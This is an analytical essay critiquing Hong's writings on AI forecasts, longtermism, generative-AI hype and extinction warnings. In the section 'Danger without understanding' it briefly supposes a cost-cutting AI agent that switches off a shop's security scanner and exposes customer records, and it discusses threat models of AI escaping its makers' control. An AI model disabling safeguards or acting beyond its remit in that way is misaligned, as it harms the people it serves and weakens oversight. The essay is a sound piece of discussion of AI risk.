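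Optimistic forecasts also support Hong's claim that forecasts affect the present. They attract money and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, became a shared plan for the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since firms knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. But its power to license action depended on accuracy. The plan was useful because it was specific and chipmakers kept meeting it. If they had missed the target year after year, a firm would have had little reason to plan its factories around it.

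Recent AGI forecasts have also moved closer, whereas Hong's account would lead one to expect further postponement. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median expert estimate for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the estimate for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These revisions may prove mistaken.

Accuracy matters most to people who have to act on a forecast. A school that believed the experts in mid-2022 had no reason to change how it set essays that autumn. As Hong would expect, the forecast justified a decision, in this case to do nothing. The forecast was wrong, and teachers had to deal with the consequences.

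### The 10,000-year clock

Hong's essay *Clock* deals with a much longer horizon. It appears in *Predictions* (2026), a collection whose editors, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, asked contributors to write their own predictions to reveal present worries. The clock is a real project, proposed in 1995 by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who wanted to build a clock that would tick once a year and run for 10,000 years. Díaz Alva (2026) writes in *Between Two Clocks* that it is now under construction in a 500-foot shaft on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's ranch in Texas and has cost 42 million dollars. Bezos calls it a symbol of long-term thinking.

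In *Clock*, Hong imagines looking back on this project from about the mid-2030s, half a century after 1986, when he says it began. The clock is still unfinished and Bezos has lost interest. Other rich men's survival bunkers are failing because the start-ups that made their sensors have vanished. The narrator meets an entrepreneur who boasts of having seen the clock but can only recite a slogan when asked what he really saw. The remark that AI development has "plateaued in recent years" is part of this invented future, not a description of AI in 2026. In their *Introduction*, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso mention that some contributors felt events had challenged parts of their predictions before the book came out.

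The story applies Hong's theory to a much longer timescale. Individual technologies fail within a few years, but a promise about the next ten millennia can keep borrowing legitimacy for decades. The narrator compares the clock to Albert Speer's designs for the Nazi rally ground at Nuremberg. Speer is said to have drawn the site as it would look in ruins a thousand years later, so that the regime could claim the grandeur of ancient Rome in advance.

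### Is longtermism a "paper-thin rationale"?

Hong's narrator says the clock rests on a "paper-thin rationale": future people will outnumber us, so we ought to maximise their needs. He sees the same trick in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live then. In the story, longtermism is a brief fashion of the 2020s that gave billionaires a justification for remaking civilisation.

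The argument has three premises. The first is that people's lives matter equally whenever they live. Most people would think it wrong, for example, to bury nuclear waste in a container that will poison a town in 2,000 years. The second is that the future could be very large. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million would be born every year, or 100 trillion over a million years. The third is that we can improve these people's prospects, above all by preventing human extinction. On these figures, an action that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million future lives on average.

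Hong's summary leaves out the third premise, which is the most vulnerable part of the argument. It is very hard to know whether an action today will change the risk of extinction by one in a million, or even whether it will raise or lower that risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so a good record on near-term questions did not show whose estimates of extinction to trust.

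Critics also reject the moral premises. Some philosophers hold that we have duties to people who will exist but no duty to bring more people into existence. If so, extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Others fear that concern for huge numbers of possible people will override the claims of the living. Díaz Alva cites a 2013 dissertation in which the longtermist Nicholas Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has a reason to re-examine the premises.

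These are serious objections to the argument itself. Hong's narrator suggests that billionaires found longtermism flattering. That may explain how it became popular and well funded, but it has no bearing on whether future people count or whether we can help them.

Concern about AI does not require longtermism. According to Sarma and colleagues, some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, well within the lifetime of most people now alive. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in that time, the expected loss would be 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations. People can dispute the 1%, but their objection would be about how dangerous AI is, which doesn't depend on the moral weight of the far future.

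## Generative AI, hype and warnings of extinction

Hong distrusts warnings about AI even when they concern people alive today. In *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, Hong (2024) argues that excitement and alarm about generative AI start from the same mistake, and that the mistake is profitable. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, produce text or images on request.

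Since several generative AI systems reached the public in 2022, people have argued over whether they are "really" intelligent, creative or sentient. Hong calls this the realness question and notes that people rarely apply consistent criteria to it. A Midjourney picture won a prize at a local fair, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly excelled at the American bar exam, and humanoid robots held a press conference at a United Nations event. People often treat such events as tests of realness, although a picture, a legal essay and an answer to a reporter have little in common. Hong sees them as rituals in which people renegotiate the boundary between themselves and machines, and argues that they settle nothing about intelligence.

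### Finding a mind in a machine

Hong explains the appeal of the realness question with an idea from the anthropologist Alfred Gell. Gell argued that people respond to art objects through abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to its likely cause, as when someone sees smoke and infers a fire. When a portrait, a carved canoe or a good-luck charm affects people, they credit it with the power to act. The charm doesn't have to be conscious, because its agency lies in how people relate to it.

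In Hong's version, abductive attribution means inferring an agent or a mind behind an object from its effects on us. For example, a reader moved by a poem infers a poet with feelings. That inference is usually right when a person wrote the poem, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so its poems can show signs of grief whether or not anything felt it.

People made the same inference long before computers. In the eighteenth century the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that seemed to eat and excrete. He had apparently loaded it with pellets beforehand, yet well into the nineteenth century commentators assumed that it contained something like a mechanical intestine. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, a chatbot with a small vocabulary that mostly repeated its users' words back to them. He had designed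 it partly to show how little a program needs to simulate conversation, but he reported that his own secretary attributed human qualities to it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's LaMDA chatbot must be sentient. Google fired him, which helped keep the story in the news.

Hong doesn't consider such people foolish, because attribution is an ordinary way of making sense of things and can be useful. Someone harmed by a biased decision may blame the algorithm because the company has hidden who was responsible. Hong calls it strategic misrecognition when the technology's owners benefit from the confusion and encourage it. For example, ChatGPT addresses users much as a person would, which the researcher Casey Fiesler describes as a technically unnecessary design choice.

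The duck shows that output alone cannot establish what produced it. But Hong's statement that generative AI recombines text and images "without meaning" is also a claim about what happens inside the machine. Foolish answers don't prove that claim any more than fluent answers prove understanding.

### Tests as public drama

Alan Turing tried to avoid the question of inner process. He thought the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in 1950 he offered the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, as a substitute. In the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which.

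Hong emphasises how theatrical the rules of Turing's imitation game were. The interrogator was to be an average person with no special knowledge and would have five minutes. Turing suggested that the machine wait about 30 seconds before answering a sum, as a person might. Following the media scholar Simone Natale, Hong concludes that deception was part of AI from the start. Later researchers often treated success in the game as the final proof of machine intelligence. The Loebner Prize staged the game as a contest from 1990 to 2020, though Minsky called the prize a publicity stunt.

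GPT-4's bar exam result shows how a modern test can mislead. OpenAI announced that the model had scored in the 90th percentile. Hong cites a re-evaluation by Martínez (2024), who found that the company had not specified how it estimated the percentile and had apparently used a skewed set of human scores. The same answers can earn a high or middling percentile depending on whose scores they are compared with.

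A better comparison group would fix that problem, but Hong also objects to the contest itself. He borrows the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello's idea of a "regime of justification", the set of tests that a society accepts as proof. Once exam scores become the accepted test of a machine lawyer, anyone who points out that lawyers must also earn their clients' trust seems to be changing the subject. A spectacular demonstration of this kind can also help a company raise money before its product is reliable, because venture capital depends on expectations of enormous success.

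Hong thinks the most serious consequence of such tests is that they devalue human work. For example, a translator might earn $600 for a brochure until her client switches to software and offers her $150 to correct the result. The client can't tell the two versions apart, so he concludes that her skill was never worth $600. Hong calls this "a sort of Turing Test for the precariat" (workers without secure jobs). In his view, image generators lower the value that everyone places on artists' work more than they replace artists.

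Whether the client is right depends on the quality of the translation. If it contains errors that his customers can see but he can't, he has mistaken work that looks good for work that is good, as Hong fears. If it is just as good, his customers lose nothing, but the translator still loses $450. Hong expects the industry to settle for minimally convincing output, but one would have to check that prediction trade by trade.

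As an alternative, Hong recommends the "Weizenbaum test", which the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe proposed in 2023. The test involves asking whether people should build a technology merely because they can, who will benefit and who will lose out. For the brochure, that would mean considering the translator's lost income as well as the client's saving. The test can't replace performance tests, though, because nobody can weigh the benefits without knowing how well the software translates.

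### The case against both camps

Hong's argument about AI risk begins with an apparent quarrel. On one side he places enthusiasts such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that AI would save the world. On the other he places people who fear catastrophe, and he cites two documents from the same year. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Hong thinks the camps are closer than they look:

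1. Both treat today's generative AI as a direct route to AGI.
2. They do so because they mistake humanlike output for a humanlike inner process.
3. This mistake makes AGI seem imminent and inevitable.
4. If AGI is coming anyway, the companies and experts already building it seem best placed to manage it, so they remain free to continue.
5. Hype and alarm therefore serve the same interests.

He returns to the idea in "Clock", his story in Hogan and colleagues' collection. The narrator hears about a new Doomsday Clock that will show how close the world is to an AI apocalypse. Its backers are also funding the biggest AI projects, and the narrator decides that utopia and dystopia are "identical twins".

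### What the warnings asked for

The pause letter supports Hong's claim that those who fear catastrophe see a direct route from present systems to AGI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote its warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter called for an immediate halt, which implies a belief that the systems of 2023 were close to something dangerous. Andreessen fits the claim less well because, in Hong's summary, he expects AI to save the world through productivity growth and consumer spending, neither of which requires AGI.

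Hong's evidence that there is no direct route is also thin, because he relies on one forecast about AI to dismiss others. He cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was writing in December 2022 about what to expect from GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

His claim about inevitability is harder to defend. According to Hong, the extinction statement makes AI a priority "precisely because" its superhuman ability and universal adoption are "virtually guaranteed". Decential's *We'll do better stuff* reproduces the sentence, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not describe AI's superhuman ability or universal adoption as guaranteed. Governments try to prevent nuclear war because they think it is possible but avoidable.

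The pause letter contradicts Hong more directly, since there is little point in asking to halt something unstoppable. Hong mentions the request, yet he writes that both camps want the industry's leaders to keep building at their own discretion. His criticism would be better supported if he limited it to executives. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes them declaring that AGI is coming "whether we like it or not", as if nobody had decided to build it.

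### Danger without understanding

AI could be dangerous without anything like a human mind. Suppose a shop tells a software agent to cut the cost of running its website. The agent switches off the security scanner because it uses a lot of computing time, and that night thieves copy the customer records. The shop's loss is the same whether or not the agent understood what the scanner was for.

Arguments for extreme risk are based on a hypothetical system that is far more capable, pursues an objective its makers did not intend, and acts faster than they can stop it. People can dispute each of these assumptions, but none requires the system to be conscious. Hong's own borrowing from Gell supports this point, because Gell separated an object's agency from any consciousness it might have.

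Some writers on AI risk do make the mistake Hong describes. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable proportion define uncontrollable AI by consciousness, sentience or other mental states. One paper divides history at the moment when AI becomes self-conscious, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. But the reviewers left out books and blogs, which they say dominate the debate, so their sample can't show how common the mistake is among the people who shape that debate.

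AI has also produced results whose validity doesn't depend on impressing anyone. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The conjecture held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match it continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed logical rules, so how well the argument is written doesn't affect whether it passes.

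The proof doesn't show that the model has a humanlike grasp of topology, and Hong would be right to object if someone offered it as evidence of a mind. It also doesn't establish a direct route to AGI, since computers can check answers this completely in few other fields. But abductive attribution cannot explain the result, because the spheres are counterexamples regardless of how anyone feels about the machine that found them.

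### Whose interests the warnings serve

The conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best evidence for a common interest behind hype and alarm. In February 2022 he called techno-optimism "the only good solution to our current problems". In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement during a world tour on which he met national leaders, developers and students. Fortune (2023) reported that at one stop a protester with a megaphone accused him of risking humanity's destruction for his ego. Inside, admirers wanted selfies and advice on building a start-up's "moat" against competitors. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is 'Optimistic' He Can Get the AI Laws He Wants* charged that he was diverting leaders' attention from AI's existing problems to a hypothetical apocalypse.

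Hong connects the tour with a share sale in early 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion. A warning that a product might end the world does signal to investors that it is powerful, though they also knew how many people were using ChatGPT.

In June 2023, however, Altman told an audience in India that AI was "wildly overhyped in the short term", according to Fortune (2023). Hong could answer that modest claims about the short term protect Altman's promises about the next decade. But if optimism, alarm and modesty all serve OpenAI, nothing Altman says could count against Hong's theory, so his speeches are weak evidence for it.

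Proposed laws offer a better check, because they show what people who warn about AI want companies to do. O'Sullivan, whose view is close to Hong's, argues that talk of superintelligence presents AI's builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that calls for huge investment and "minimal regulation". Yet by his own account, a 2023 American executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, put its strongest obligations on the developers of the largest models. The Center for AI Safety also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that Bareis and colleagues discuss. It would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The Center is unlikely to have helped draft such a bill if it wanted to leave companies free to build as they liked. Large companies may still prefer rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow,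 but they would have to accept limits on what they can do themselves.

In autumn 2026 some of the strongest criticism of AI companies came from people who had warned of catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the pause letter, urged safety-minded staff to quit in his October post *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Hong makes much the same charge, but he infers that the warnings help the companies in that race. Bengio's appeal follows from taking the warnings seriously, yet it would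 draw staff away from those companies.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. A firm that sells flood barriers gains when people fear floods, but that doesn't change how likely a flood is. The firm's interest is a reason to check its warning with a forecaster who has nothing to sell.

### What drops off the agenda

Hong also worries about which problems the public stops discussing. He criticises Geoffrey Hinton, whose research contributed to modern machine learning, for saying that concerns such as racial disparities "aren't as existentially serious" as the danger of AI taking over. It is hard to dispute that extinction would be the worst outcome for humanity, but Hinton's remark is a poor guide to what a legislature should do this year, because that also depends on how likely each harm is and what a law could achieve.

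McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) write in *(Un)stable diffusions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Hong's article, that the pause letter framed months of media coverage. They warn against "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that repeats the exaggerations of the industry's promoters. In their view, hype, whether hopeful or fearful, helps its producers keep power and steer policy.

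Months of coverage do not show that present harms received less attention as a result. Checking this would require counting stories about, say, workplace surveillance before and after March 2023. Some remedies would also address both concerns. An independent auditor with access to a company's systems could look for racial bias as well as dangerous abilities. Hong's complaint is stronger when companies choose the tests and publish the scores themselves, as OpenAI did with the bar exam.

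### Hong among the critics of AI hype

Hong takes much of his account of language models from the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who helped popularise the description of these models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine words without grasping their meaning. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2025) object, as Hong does, to the presentation of AGI as inevitable. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) makes an argument close to Hong's about devaluation. She lists the metaphor of the mind as a computer and the "ghost work" of hidden labourers among the ways the industry dehumanises people.

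Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, and connect these movements with eugenics. Hong relies on this history in "Clock".

By 2026 other critics were also treating hope and doom as a pair. Demos (2026), in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, writes of a "boomer-doomer dialectic", and Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, describes the choice between apocalypse and a quasi-religious calling as one of the building blocks of the hype around ChatGPT. This agreement adds little independent support for Hong's argument, because the critics are often interpreting the same few public figures.

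Some opponents of the industry think that exposing hype is not enough. The essay *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype but objects to critics who concentrate on it, for instance by calling AI a con or fear of it advertising. This criticism applies only partly to Hong. His account of AI risk depends on the technology being less than it seems, but the translator he describes could lose her income even to software that works perfectly well.

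Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, which Hong cites against predictive algorithms. In the new essay, all three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

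They disagree with people who predict AGI mainly about the effects of more capable AI. They argue that the pace of these effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in the machines. On this view, a translation program could improve every month, but its effect on translators would still depend on whether publishers trusted it, who was liable for its mistakes and what the translators' contracts allowed.
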